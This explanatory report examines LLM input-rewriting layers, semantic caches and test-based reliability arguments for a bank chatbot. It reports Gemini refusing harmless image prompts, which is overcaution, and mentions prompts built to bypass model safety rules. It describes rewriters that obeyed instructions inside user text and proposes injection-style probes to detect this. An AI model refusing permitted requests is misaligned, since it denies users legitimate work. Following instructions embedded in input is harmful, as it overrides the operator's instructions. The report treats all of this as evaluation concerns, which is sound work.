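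The same study provides little evidence on whether the paraphrases changed the questions' meaning, because the researchers left manual checks to future work. Instead, they looked at how 34 models answered the paraphrases. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which they take as a sign that the versions are equivalent. Accuracy would also be the same if both versions changed the meaning equally often.

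Two instructions in the paraphrasing prompt may have caused errors. One was to avoid negations, which makes a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?" hard to reword faithfully. The other was to complete sentence fragments naturally, but one benchmark consists of unfinished passages for which the tested model must choose the right ending. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, and errors in the paraphrases may explain part of that drop.

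Both of these paraphrasers were research tools that produced varied wordings of carefully edited questions. A canonicalizing rewriter instead turns varied wordings into a standard one, and it has to work on whatever customers type. The rewriter that Sarkar and colleagues tested is a closer comparison because it worked on real chatbot prompts, though it wasn't part of a live product either. About a quarter of its rewrites did not strongly keep the user's intent.

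Sarkar and colleagues' error analysis includes cases in which the rewriter answered the prompt instead of rewriting it. When a prompt began with "modify:", the rewriter modified the text that followed, even though it had been instructed in capital letters not to answer. A rewriter that confuses the user's request with its own instructions will probably have similar trouble with an instruction in a pasted letter. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the 19% of cases in which GPT-4o's rewrite led to a worse result to two broad causes, this error and prompts that tried to get around a model's safety rules. They do not give a separate rate for this error.

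### What companies measure in live products

Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe a rewriter that Amazon used in its voice assistant, Alexa. It learned from customers who repeated themselves. If people who said "play maj and dragons" often went on to say "play imagine dragons", and the second request worked, the system started replacing the first with the second. In simplified form, request t could replace request s if

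P(a customer who says s goes on to say t) × P(t succeeds) > P(s succeeds)

Suppose "play maj and dragons" works 10% of the time. Half of the customers who say it then say "play imagine dragons", which works 90% of the time. The left side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is above 0.10, so the second request can replace the first.

This rule compares how often the requests succeed, not what they mean. A request counted as successful if the system detected no failure, such as a customer saying "stop" or Alexa failing to find the song. If a customer got the wrong song and let it play, that could count as a success.

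In tests on live traffic, Amazon's rewriter had 11.8 wins for every loss and reduced the defect rate by more than 30%. If a win is a rewrite that improved the outcome and a loss is one that worsened it, about one in 13 of the rewrites that affected the outcome made it worse. Amazon also compared each rewrite with the original request and filtered out rewrites that led to significantly more problems.

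*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) explains how a live rewriter can distort the data it learns from. Suppose Alexa often mishears a request for the song "Team" as "play theme", and the rewriter corrects it to "play team by lorde". The logs now record "play theme" as successful. If the system attributes that success to the original words, it drops the correction, the failures return, and the cycle starts again. Conversely, "play la da dee" works without a rewrite, but if a bad rewrite changes it to "play lady", the system may attribute the failure to the original words.

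The 2022 system therefore judges each rewrite by how it performs against the unchanged request. The researchers tested the system by using automatic scores and manual checks to find rewrites that made the customer's experience significantly better or worse. It reduced defects by up to 31% compared with the old system. The paper reports precision and recall as gains over the old system, so readers can't tell from them how often either system was wrong.

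Companies that rewrite shopping searches use other measures. *RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems* (2025) argues that no single rewrite of a query is the correct one. It scores a rewrite on how well the products it finds fit the original query, how much they differ from what that query found, and how likely shoppers are to click on or buy them. Because the score rewards variety, it does not penalize false splits. *IterQR* (2025), about search at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, also scores how relevant each rewrite is to the original query, to measure whether it kept the customer's intention.

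*Relevance Matters* (2026) reports a seven-day test on 10% of a shopping search engine's traffic. The new rewriter raised the conversion rate by 0.181% and the click-through rate by 0.082% compared with the previous one. Such figures can help a company choose between rewriters, but they do not measure how many rewrites were wrong. A rewriter that misread 2% of queries could still raise both rates if it improved enough of the others.

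### The Gemini images of February 2024

In a well-known case, Google's Gemini chatbot appeared to add content that users hadn't asked for. Fortune (2024) reported that Gemini had depicted everyone from colonial figures to the pope as people of color. Google paused Gemini's images of people on February 22, 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. He did not mention prompt rewriting.

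Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* states as fact that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make images more diverse. The headline of Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) makes a similar claim.

In a Washington Post story republished by Anchorage Daily News (2024), Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, said Google might have been adding terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" could become "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". She said it might instead have given priority to images with darker skin tones when choosing which to display. Google declined to answer the Post's questions.

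Both causes would produce similar pictures, so users could see that something was wrong but not whether a rewriter had caused it. Someone would need the text that the image model received to find out.

Raghavan's examples suggest how to test for this error. A request for "someone walking a dog" leaves the person's appearance open, so an added description contradicts nothing, but it could contradict a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog". If testers used only open requests, the additions would seem to work as intended. Brookings (2024) describes image generators both failing to show diverse people and adding diversity where it was inappropriate, so a test set needs both kinds of request.

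### Whether some customers get more errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose one group of customers sends a tenth of all messages, and the bank's layer changes the meaning of 12% of that group's messages and 2% of everyone else's. The overall error rate would be 3%.

We might expect such differences partly because a layer has to choose a standard form, and some people's ordinary writing is further from it. Sperduti and Moreo warn that normalization can remove features of a dialect, and note that sociolinguists regard many unusual spellings as variations that can express regional or group identity, not as errors. Dialects also have their own words, such as the Indian English "prepone", which means to move something to an earlier date. A corrector without that word in its dictionary might change "please prepone my loan payment" to "please postpone my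 loan payment", which reverses the request.

Alexa's 2019 method could have a similar effect. It used the same rewrites for all customers and learned only from requests that enough people had made. If a phrase meant one thing to most customers and something else to speakers of a dialect, the rewrite would probably reflect the majority's meaning.

Researchers have more direct evidence about main models than about layers. Sarkar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which found that undesirable model behavior disproportionately affects people with less education or lower English proficiency. A rewriter could reduce that gap by giving the main model clearer text, or widen it by misinterpreting these people's prompts more often than others'.

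None of the three rewriting studies above tests this. Li and colleagues and Lunardi and colleagues started from edited English questions. Sarkar and colleagues used English conversations and compared results by subject and length, but not by the writer's dialect or first language.

The bank would have to test each group separately, with enough messages from each. If people check 300 randomly chosen messages from a group and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If they check only 30 and find none, the rate is probably below 10%.

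### Building tests for each error

To measure false splits, the bank can collect several wordings of each request and count the pairs that get different canonical forms. To measure false merges, it can count the pairs of different requests that get the same form. It needs both figures because a layer can avoid all false merges by returning every message unchanged, or all false splits by giving every message the same label.

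The false-merge rate can be low even when the layer mislabels every message in a class. Suppose the bank has 100 classes with ten messages in each. These 1,000 messages form 495,000 pairs from different classes. If the layer labels every theft report as a late card, it merges 10 × 10 = 100 of those pairs, so the false-merge rate is only 0.02%, but every customer who reports a theft gets a delivery estimate. The bank should check the results for each class as well as the overall rate.

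An evaluation should also test minimal pairs, which are nearly identical messages that belong in different classes, such as "block my card" and "unblock my card". The layer should give the two messages different canonical forms, both correct.

Testers can check for dropped conditions by adding a "not", an "only" or a date to a message and checking whether the output keeps its meaning. Code can easily check dates, amounts and names. Negation is harder to check because "keep the rent payment" means the same as "don't cancel the rent payment" but has no negative word. The same code can detect added content by looking for dates, amounts or names in the output that do not appear in the message or the earlier conversation.

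Messages that fit no class need a separate test set. The bank should measure how many of them the layer assigns to a class anyway, which the NeMo Guardrails evaluation did not do. It should also measure how many ordinary messages the layer wrongly rejects.

A few dozen targeted messages can show whether a rewriter answers, obeys or refuses its input instead of rewriting it. They might include simple factual questions, prompts that begin with "modify:", pasted letters with a harmless instruction such as "reply in French", and customers' accounts of threats or fraud. These errors are usually easy to recognize in the output.

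The idempotence check is harder to interpret for a rewriter that uses sampling, because the same input may produce different text each time. Testers should first run the rewriter several times on the raw input to see how much its output varies, then see whether a second pass adds changes beyond that variation. An enhancement rewriter will often fail the check because it can keep adding detail.

Some errors pass this check. If the layer changes "A thief has my card" to "My new card has not arrived", a second pass will probably leave the new sentence unchanged. An intent classifier outputs a label, so testers can instead give it a standard sentence for each label and check that it returns that label.

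### Using one model to judge another

Code can compare labels exactly, but two rewrites may use different words for the same request. Checking thousands of them by hand is expensive, so researchers often ask a language model whether the meaning has changed.

A language model used as a judge may be overconfident. In the 100 conversations that Sarkar and colleagues checked by hand, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme scores in 82% of cases, compared with 12% for the human raters. Those scores were for the quality of the prompts and answers. The researchers relied on human ratings of whether a rewrite kept the user's intent, so their study does not show how well GPT-4o would judge that.

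Using two judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of the rewrites that change the meaning, both will miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they misread the same messages. For example, a rewriter and two judges may all take "My card was taken" to mean theft when a cash machine has kept the card.

Li and colleagues used judges from two different companies, which may reduce this problem. But one judge, GLM 5.3 Flash, was also one of the four models they tested. It could reject paraphrases that it interpreted differently from the originals, and those may be the ones it would have answered differently. Its answers may therefore look more stable than they would on an independently chosen set of paraphrases.

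False alarms are another problem, especially when real errors are rare. Suppose a rewriter changes the meaning of 2% of messages, and the judge catches 95% of those errors but also rejects 5% of good rewrites. The judge then rejects 6.8% of all rewrites (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05), more than three times the true error rate. Only about 28% of the rejected rewrites contain a real error.

The bank can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Let s be the share of changed meanings that the judge catches and a the share of good rewrites that it rejects. Then

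true error rate = (rejection rate − a) / (s − a)

In the example, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 2%. But a small mistake in *a*, the share of good rewrites that the judge rejects, changes the result a great deal. If *a* is 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.8% rejection rate implies a true error rate of 3.1%. The people checking the sample should therefore look at rewrites that the judge accepted as well as those it rejected. They should also repeat the check whenever someone changes the judge's instructions, because rewording them can change its verdicts.

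## What happens when the layer is unsure or wrong?

A bank that has measured its layer's error rate still does not know which messages the layer got wrong. During a conversation, the bank can act on signs of a possible error, such as a low confidence score. Afterwards, it can look for customers who had to repeat or correct themselves.

### What a threshold can catch

Suppose the layer gives each of 10,000 messages a confidence score and gets 200 of them wrong. The bank sets a threshold so that the 500 lowest-scoring messages trigger a clarifying question, such as "Are you waiting for a new card, or has someone taken your card?" If those 500 include 120 of the mistakes, the other 9,500 contain 80, so the error rate among messages handled without a question is 0.84%, down from 2% when the layer never asks.

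The bank would also question 380 customers whose messages the layer had read correctly. It asks about four questions for each error it prevents, so the threshold is worthwhile if an error does more harm than about four questions. A higher threshold would probably prevent fewer errors per question, because the next 500 messages should contain fewer errors. If the scores were useless, even the first 500 would contain only about 10 errors. The calculation also assumes that every customer answers and that the system understands the answers.

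If the bank instead sent those 500 messages to the main model unchanged, the model would receive the inputs the layer was meant to keep from reaching it. The 0.84% error rate would then apply only to the messages the layer converted. If the main model misread 100 of the 500, there would be 180 errors in 10,000 messages, or 1.8%, which is hardly better than having no threshold.

A single threshold also doesn't account for how serious an error would be. The bank could require more confidence whenever "card stolen" is one of the plausible labels, and less when the choice is between two delivery questions. But no threshold catches mistakes with high scores, and some of the remaining 80 may be thefts.

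A classifier usually produces a score, but a rewriter that returns only text does not. The bank could run the rewriter several times on each message and treat differences between the rewrites as a sign of uncertainty. This multiplies the number of model calls and misses any misreading that the rewriter repeats.

### Ways to handle a doubtful message

A clarifying question works best when its options are canonical forms, because the layer can then use the customer's choice, such as "I am waiting for a new card", without interpreting it. The list also needs a "something else" option in case none of the forms matches what the customer meant.

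In their 2019 work on Alexa, Ponnusamy and colleagues avoided asking customers to confirm rewrites wherever they could, because the question would annoy them. That makes sense for song requests, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, but a customer about to send someone £600 would probably accept a question.

The bank can also hand the conversation to a person, who can handle requests the designers never listed. At four minutes each, the 500 doubtful messages would take about 33 hours of staff time, and customers might have to wait. The employee needs to see the raw input, because someone who sees only "My new card has not arrived" cannot tell that the customer wrote about a thief.

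A second model can also check that each rewrite means the same as the original before the main model acts on it. The judge from the earlier example, which catches 95% of changed meanings and rejects 5% of good rewrites, would catch 190 of the 200 errors and reject 490 good rewrites, leaving 10 errors in 9,320 messages. That is far better than the threshold, but it requires 10,000 extra model calls, each of which delays an answer, and the bank still needs a fallback for the 680 rejected messages. The benefit shrinks if the judge makes mistakes on the same messages as the rewriter.

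Passing both the original message and the rewrite to the main model costs less. The model then receives "and I fly on Friday" even if the rewrite omitted it. But the customer's wording can affect the answer again, and the model has to choose which version to follow when they conflict. The bank could instruct it to ask the customer when that happens, though it may not detect every conflict.

Finally, the product can show customers the rewrite and let them reverse it, though few products do. A line such as "You are waiting for a new card. Not right?" is quick to read and doesn't interrupt the customer. It helps only if customers read it and the bank can undo the action. If the bank cannot recall a payment, the line has to appear before the money leaves, so it becomes a confirmation question.

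### Raw input or no input

When the layer breaks down or produces nothing usable, the product can either continue without it, which engineers call failing open, or stop, which they call failing closed. An electric door lock similarly either unlocks or stays locked in a power cut.

Venice, which offers image generation to developers, documents a prompt enhancement feature that can add up to about 30 seconds to a request. The feature fails open, so if the rewriter fails or the system skips it, the image model receives the original prompt and the service reports no error. The only sign is that the response lacks the field containing the enhanced prompt, so developers who don't check for it could miss the failure. For repeatable results, Venice suggests enhancing a prompt once, saving the rewrite and reusing that exact text with enhancement switched off.

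*Keeping PII out of AI prompts*, a small first-hand account by the developer Okumuson, describes the opposite policy. In the app, personal assistants handle everyday tasks for members, and Google's Gemini summarizes the notes on each task. The notes can include passwords, door codes and card numbers, so a filter with fixed rules replaces names with tokens such as "Child 1" and phone numbers with "[phone]", and hides some lines completely. If the filter blocks a text, the app doesn't call Gemini, rather than sending it the raw notes.

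The first full test of this filter passed while a made-up password was still reaching Gemini. The test read a log that kept only the first 1,500 characters of each prompt, and the notes came after that point. The sample notes also lacked the ">" that the real app puts before each line, and the rules for a password on its own line did not allow for it. Okumuson then generated 20,178 artificial cases, many of them formatted by the app's own code, and the first run found 6,626 leaks.

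Fixing those leaks did not make the filter reliable on new wording. On four sets of phrasings written after the rules were tuned, it handled 155 of 187 cases correctly. A stricter version hides every line that mentions a password, code, card or account, plus up to four short lines below it. On two further sets, it handled 146 of 160 cases correctly and let something through in the other 14. Failing closed only helps when the filter detects a problem. The stricter version also hid 9 of 125 harmless notes.

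The later version of the test compares the exact length of the prompt that Gemini receives with the expected length. For three days the prompt was one character short because a coding mistake had put all the filtered notes in the space for the task's title. Nothing private had leaked, so a search for passwords would have missed the mistake.

Failing open is safer when the raw input is harmless and the layer only improves the result. If Venice's rewriter fails, the user gets a plainer picture of a cabin, which is better than no picture. Failing closed is safer when the layer removes something that the main model must never receive, or when a misreading could trigger an action that is hard to reverse. It also suits a bank that has tested its main model only on canonical forms. But stopping with only an error message can also do harm, because a customer reporting a theft needs a phone number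 or a "block my card" button.

The bank can choose a policy for each action. Its assistant might answer questions about opening hours from the raw input but refuse to move money without a valid canonical form. The bank should also plan for the layer failing completely, because a policy designed for 500 doubtful messages would then apply to all 10,000.

### Learning from customers who try again

Some errors can be detected only because customers rephrase their requests. The Alexa rewriter learned from these rephrasings to replace requests that usually failed with ones that usually worked. Ponnusamy and colleagues built it from three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers. They divided the logs into sessions with pauses of at most 45 seconds between requests, and marked each session as a success or a failure.

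They then converted each request into a structured form, such as "play music, album = despicable me", so that different wordings counted as evidence about the same request. The system that learned the rewrites therefore relied on its own intent classifier.

The sessions form an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one and the process ends on reaching certain states, here success or failure. In the full version of the replacement rule given earlier, the chance of going from request s to request t is a sum over every possible number of steps n:

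Σₙ P(a customer who says s reaches t in exactly n steps)

The sum includes indirect paths, so the system can learn from customers who needed several attempts. Suppose request A works 10% of the time, and half of the customers who make it try B next. B never works, but 80% of the customers who try it go on to C, which works 90% of the time. The sum for C is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and multiplying it by C's success rate gives 0.36. Leaving A alone gives 0.10, so C can replace A even if nobody says C directly after A.

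Human annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites from the Markov chain to be accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings reached 55.2% on the same requests. The comparison is biased toward the Markov chain because it includes only requests for which the Markov chain had a replacement. Still, the Markov chain could leave other requests unchanged, which is a real advantage over the neural network, which could not.

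A customer's next request is limited evidence of what they originally meant, because the system can mistake a second choice for a correction. For example, the system changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request may have failed for a while, so customers asked for something similar instead.

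The 2022 version judged each rewrite against the unchanged request. It also gave a rewrite less weight if customers followed it with a request that looked or sounded similar, since they were probably still trying to get what they wanted. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge two remaining weaknesses. Rare requests produce too little data, and if a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, the system may need as many failures as it had earlier successes before it drops the rewrite.

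Later research has looked for similar signals in chatbot conversations, where people ask for more varied things. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines 109 conversations from two public collections and reports that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction. When GPT-4o mini labeled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Training a model on the content of the feedback helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

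*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the feedback is more useful than such results suggest. In the study, models revised real chatbot answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But for the large model, when only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that revision 34% of the time. These figures are approximate, because the automatic check for fixed problems agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations.

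They also found that fewer than half of the complaints should affect answers to other users. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a personal preference. A layer that learned from this message could add "vegan" to everyone's pasta requests.

A rephrased message also doesn't show which component failed. If the bank logs the raw input, the canonical form and the answer, its staff can check whether the layer changed what the customer asked for or the main model gave a bad answer to a correct canonical form. Even then, they will miss customers who gave up or never noticed the error.

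### Reusing a stored answer

A semantic cache compares each new prompt with earlier ones and, if it finds a close enough match, returns the stored answer without calling the main model. It is usually added to save time and money, but it also acts as a canonicalization layer, with the earlier prompt as the canonical form. Everyone whose prompt matches gets identical text, which removes the random variation between repeated calls.

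False merges in a cache are more harmful than false splits, which only cause one unnecessary model call. In a false merge, a customer gets the answer to someone else's question, and the main model can't catch the error because it never processes the request.

The cache uses embeddings to measure how similar prompts are. According to *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025), existing caches, including those available for Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, apply one similarity threshold to every prompt. In the paper's test on 45,000 classification prompts, the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily, and the best threshold varied widely between stored prompts.

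Their cache, vCache, therefore learns a separate rule for each stored prompt. Whenever it calls the model for a new prompt, it records the similarity s to the nearest stored prompt and whether the stored answer would have matched the new one. It fits a curve to these records:

P(match) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

Here t is the similarity at which a match becomes as likely as not, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. The operator chooses a maximum error rate δ. If p is the probability of a match, vCache calls the model with a probability of at least

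τ = 1 − δ / (1 − p)

A customer gets a wrong answer only if the cache reuses the stored answer, which has probability 1 − τ, and that answer is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. Setting the product of these probabilities equal to δ gives the formula for τ. With δ = 2% and p = 90%, vCache calls the model 80% of the time, and reusing the answer the other 20% of the time produces errors in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases. With p = 99%, τ is negative, so vCache can always reuse the answer. vCache estimates p from only a few records, so it deliberately uses a low estimate.

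The guarantee assumes that prompts arrive as independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the curve has the right shape. In tests with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, vCache stayed within its limits. Compared with fixed thresholds, it reused answers up to 12.5 times as often and had error rates up to 26 times lower. It was more cautious on the classification prompts when the limit was below 1.5%.

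In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested vCache against other methods, including their own cache, Surplus. They used five prompt streams and error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for 15 combinations.

| Method | Combinations within the limit | Worst error rate, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed similarity threshold of 0.97 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 times |
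| Fixed similarity threshold of 0.99 | 10 of 15 | 5.2 times |
| Threshold set once on the first 10% of prompts | 12 of 15 | 18.0 times |
| vCache | 14 of 15 | 1.4 times |
| Surplus | 15 of 15 | 0.84 times |

vCache's one failure appears to have come on a stream sorted by category, which breaks the assumption that the distribution doesn't change. A bank would see a similar shift if a printing fault delayed thousands of cards in one week.

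On the three shuffled streams, vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors its limit allowed, so it could have reused more answers. It doesn't reuse a stored prompt's answer until it has at least four records for that prompt. Surplus avoids this delay by pooling the records of paraphrases, and on these streams it reused answers 40% more often. *MVR-cache* (2026) instead improves the similarity measure to increase reuse. It keeps vCache's error limit but requires training.

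Surplus also audits itself by sending the model a random share of the prompts it could have answered from the cache. If it audits 5% of them and finds three wrong answers, it estimates that it has served 3 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 57 other wrong answers. This estimate is right on average, whatever order the prompts arrive in, but only if the check on each audited answer is accurate. The bank could also audit its layer by having staff read a random sample of conversions.

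The limit caps wrong answers as a share of all prompts, so the error rate among reused answers can be much higher. At a limit of 1%, vCache reused answers for 3.5% of the web searches in one stream, so up to 29% of those reused answers could have been wrong without exceeding the limit. vCache made fewer errors than the limit allowed, and the actual figure was between about 3% and 16%.

Schroeder and colleagues count a stored answer as wrong only if it differs from what the model would say now, so an answer that repeats the model's mistake counts as correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a reconstruction of vCache and found that 62% to 92% of the reused answers did not match the true answers, about the same as the model's own error rate.

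A second model can compare the new prompt with the cached one before the cache reuses an answer. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that this adds a model call to many requests and cancels much of the saving. The paper proposes running the check after the first customer has been answered and approving the match for future use. The first customer then loses no time, but if the checker wrongly approves a match, later customers get the wrong answer. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a cache that deletes an entry when feedback shows that its answer was wrong. These deletions slightly reduce reuse.

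Similarity is a weaker guide to whether an answer can be reused in longer conversations. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Atalar, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the similarity of requests and their histories separates acceptable reuses from unacceptable ones. It scored 0.62 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *SemanticALLI* (2026) argues that even for single messages, similarity can capture the idea of a request but miss the constraints that make an answer correct. "How much did I spend in March?" and "How much did I spend in April?" are very similar sentences but need different answers.

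Some answers are unsafe to reuse even when the question is worded identically. The answer to "What's my balance?" depends on the customer and changes after each payment. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a paper on coding assistants, describes three precautions: a separate cache for each workspace, an expiry time for each answer, and a "do not cache" flag for sensitive prompts. The bank could reuse stored answers about its opening hours for all customers until the hours change, but it should look up a balance every time.

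## What does a canonicalization layer add to assurance based on testing?

Suppose the bank's managers will launch the assistant only if the developers can show that it mishandles at most 5% of messages. The developers can't test every wording, so they need an argument that their test results will hold for the messages customers send. A canonicalization layer lets them split that argument into two parts.

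### The argument in its strongest form

If the layer converts every customer message into one of fifty canonical forms, and the main model receives only those forms, the developers can test every input the main model will ever get. They still have to show that the layer gives each message the right form, but whether a form is right is usually easier to judge than whether an answer is good.

Every message then takes one of three routes: the layer gives it the right form, gives it a wrong form, or sends it to the fallback. Assume the worst, that every wrong form leads to a failure. Then

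failure rate ≤ W + R + F × r

where W is the share of messages that get a wrong form, R is the main model's failure rate on right forms, F is the share that goes to the fallback, and r is the failure rate there.

This sum holds even if the layer and the main model tend to fail on the same messages. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bound for safety checks on AI agents. Each stage's guarantee is the next stage's assumption. If three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For the bank's two stages, the layer and the main model, the lower bound is p₁ + p₂ − 1.

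### Fifty forms, 300 runs each

The developers run each form 300 times and see no failures. Each run uses a different, randomly chosen customer account, because the right answer to "card not arrived" depends on the dispatch date. If a form failed at least 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper bound on each form's failure rate is therefore 1% at 95% confidence.

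If developers test fifty forms and each fails 1% of the time, two or three will probably still pass by luck. Developers who plan to launch whichever forms pass therefore need a stricter standard. They can allow each form only a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, which keeps the chance that any of the fifty does so to at most 5%. A form that failed 2.3% of the time would have about a 0.1% chance of 300 successes (0.977³⁰⁰), so the bound on the failure rate that covers all fifty forms is about 2.3%. If the developers had decided in advance to launch nothing unless all fifty passed, a 1% bound would be enough, because a single form with a failure rate above 1% would block the launch at least about 95% of the time.

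To test the layer, staff take 3,000 random messages from real traffic and decide which form each one should get. The layer gives 60 of them, or 2%, the wrong form. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate across all traffic is about 1.6% to 2.6%.

Without a fallback, the bound is 2.6% + 2.3% = 4.9%, just under the managers' limit. If the layer also sends 5% of messages to a fallback that fails 10% of the time, the bound rises to 5.4%, which exceeds the limit. The layer's upper bound has a 2.5% chance of being too low and the forms' bound has a 5% chance, so the developers can claim only 92.5% confidence in the total, rather than 95%.

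More runs of the forms help only up to a point. With 700 runs each, the bound for all fifty forms falls to about 1%, but the total can't go below the layer's 2.6%. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, describe a similar floor in a system where three models answer the same question and a voting step combines their answers. If the voting step fails with probability V and the models together fail with probability M, the system fails with probability

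V + (1 − V) × M

No number of extra models can bring this below V.

### What end-to-end testing shows without a layer

The developers could instead send the same 3,000 messages through the whole assistant and judge the answers. If 60 answers are wrong, the failure rate is probably between 1.6% and 2.6%. This result doesn't depend on what the main model sees or how many forms there are, and it would be just as valid for an assistant with no layer.

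It is also a tighter bound than 4.9%, because the separate tests count every wrong form as a failure, even when the layer confuses two delivery questions and the customer still gets a usable answer. They also add 2.3 points for failures that nobody observed.

Tunctürk and colleagues compared the two approaches on a system that reads web pages and lists the official hazard statements for chemicals. Three models each read the pages for nine substances, ten times per substance. The researchers estimated from the models' separate results that the voting system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of inputs. Estimating from the voted answers instead gave a range of 1.2% to 5.0%. The first estimate assumed that the models failed independently, which implied that both weaker models would fail on the same substance in about three runs. The voted answer was wrong in only one run. Both estimates came from the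 same runs, so the comparison checks whether they are consistent, not whether the first predicts new results.

Their study also shows how repeated runs can make evidence look stronger than it is. The 267 usable runs covered only nine substances, so they were not 267 independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance once per model, the range of the estimate built from separate results widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%. Similarly, 300 runs of "card not arrived" provide good evidence about that form but none about how customers write.

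An end-to-end test result applies to a particular mix of requests. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this mix the operational profile and defines reliability as the probability of no failures in a given number of future tasks. At a 2% failure rate, ten separate requests all succeed with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the managers only want the average failure rate, end-to-end testing estimates it more simply and more precisely than the argument that uses the layer.

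### What separate tests add

The separate tests are more useful when the bank wants to know about a particular request or which part of the system caused a failure. The table compares the two approaches, assuming theft reports make up 0.1% of messages.

| What the bank wants to know | End-to-end test on 3,000 random messages | Separate tests of the layer and the forms |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | At most about 2.6%, if 60 answers are wrong | At most about 4.9%, plus any failures in the fallback |
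| How the main model handles theft reports | About 3 answers | 300 runs |
| Whether the assistant recognizes theft reports | About 3 messages | About 3 messages |
| What to repeat if the main model changes | Judging 3,000 new answers | 15,000 runs of the forms |

The developers would need about 300,000 random messages to see 300 theft reports, but with the layer they can enter the form "card stolen" 300 times in an afternoon.

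Checking the layer's output also takes less work than checking the assistant's answers. A member of staff can often tell within seconds that a message reports a theft, whereas a specialist may need several minutes to check an answer about early mortgage repayment. The correct label for a message also stays the same when the developers change the assistant, while every new answer needs a new judgement. But the 15,000 runs of the forms need checking too. Code can do this when the right result is an action, such as blocking a card. Written answers need a person or a judge model, and judge models make errors.

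A layer also leaves a record that staff can audit. NVIDIA's toolkit logs the canonical form as a separate event between the customer's message and the system's next step. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system for small language models that records more detail. For each safety decision, the system logs the stage that made it, the policy applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome. It also logs decisions to let a request through, which auditors need to find missed problems. A person still has to judge whether each decision was right.

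When one part changes, the developers can keep some of their test results. If they replace the main model, they have to retest all the canonical forms, but the layer's error rate still applies, provided the layer uses a different model. If they reword one canonical form, they need to retest only that form. If they change the layer, they can test it on the 3,000 messages that staff have already labeled. But if they keep adjusting the layer until it does well on those messages, they need a new sample to find out how well it does on others.

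Testing the parts separately can miss faults in the connections between them. When Zhou and colleagues kept all of their system's safeguards but stopped passing the evidence gathered earlier to the final check on the answer, the accuracy of that check fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Tests of each safeguard on its own would not have revealed this drop. Separate tests could also miss a mismatch between the layer's wording of a form and the wording that the card-blocking step requires. The bank therefore needs some end-to-end tests even if it relies mainly on separate ones.

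### Rare requests are still barely tested

The 300 runs show that the main model handles the canonical form "card stolen" well, but not whether the layer rewrites customers' theft reports into that form.

The sample of 3,000 messages contains about three theft reports. Even if the layer labels all three correctly, it could be misreading up to 63% of such reports, because a layer that is right only 37% of the time has a 5% chance (0.37³) of getting all three right. Misreading 63% of theft reports would add only 0.06 percentage points to the overall error rate.

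The developers therefore still have to test how differently worded messages are handled, but they test this on the layer instead of the main model. They need the 300 differently worded theft reports to do so, and once they have them, they could also send them through the whole assistant to test both parts at once.

Theft reports that the layer misses are difficult to collect. Staff who check messages labeled "card stolen" will find false alarms, but the missed reports have other labels. Searching for words such as "thief" or "stolen" finds reports that the layer probably recognizes anyway. The bank could instead look at what happened afterwards, for example by finding customers who used the chat and then reported a theft by phone within a day. This method doesn't depend on the wording of the chat message, though it misses customers who never called.

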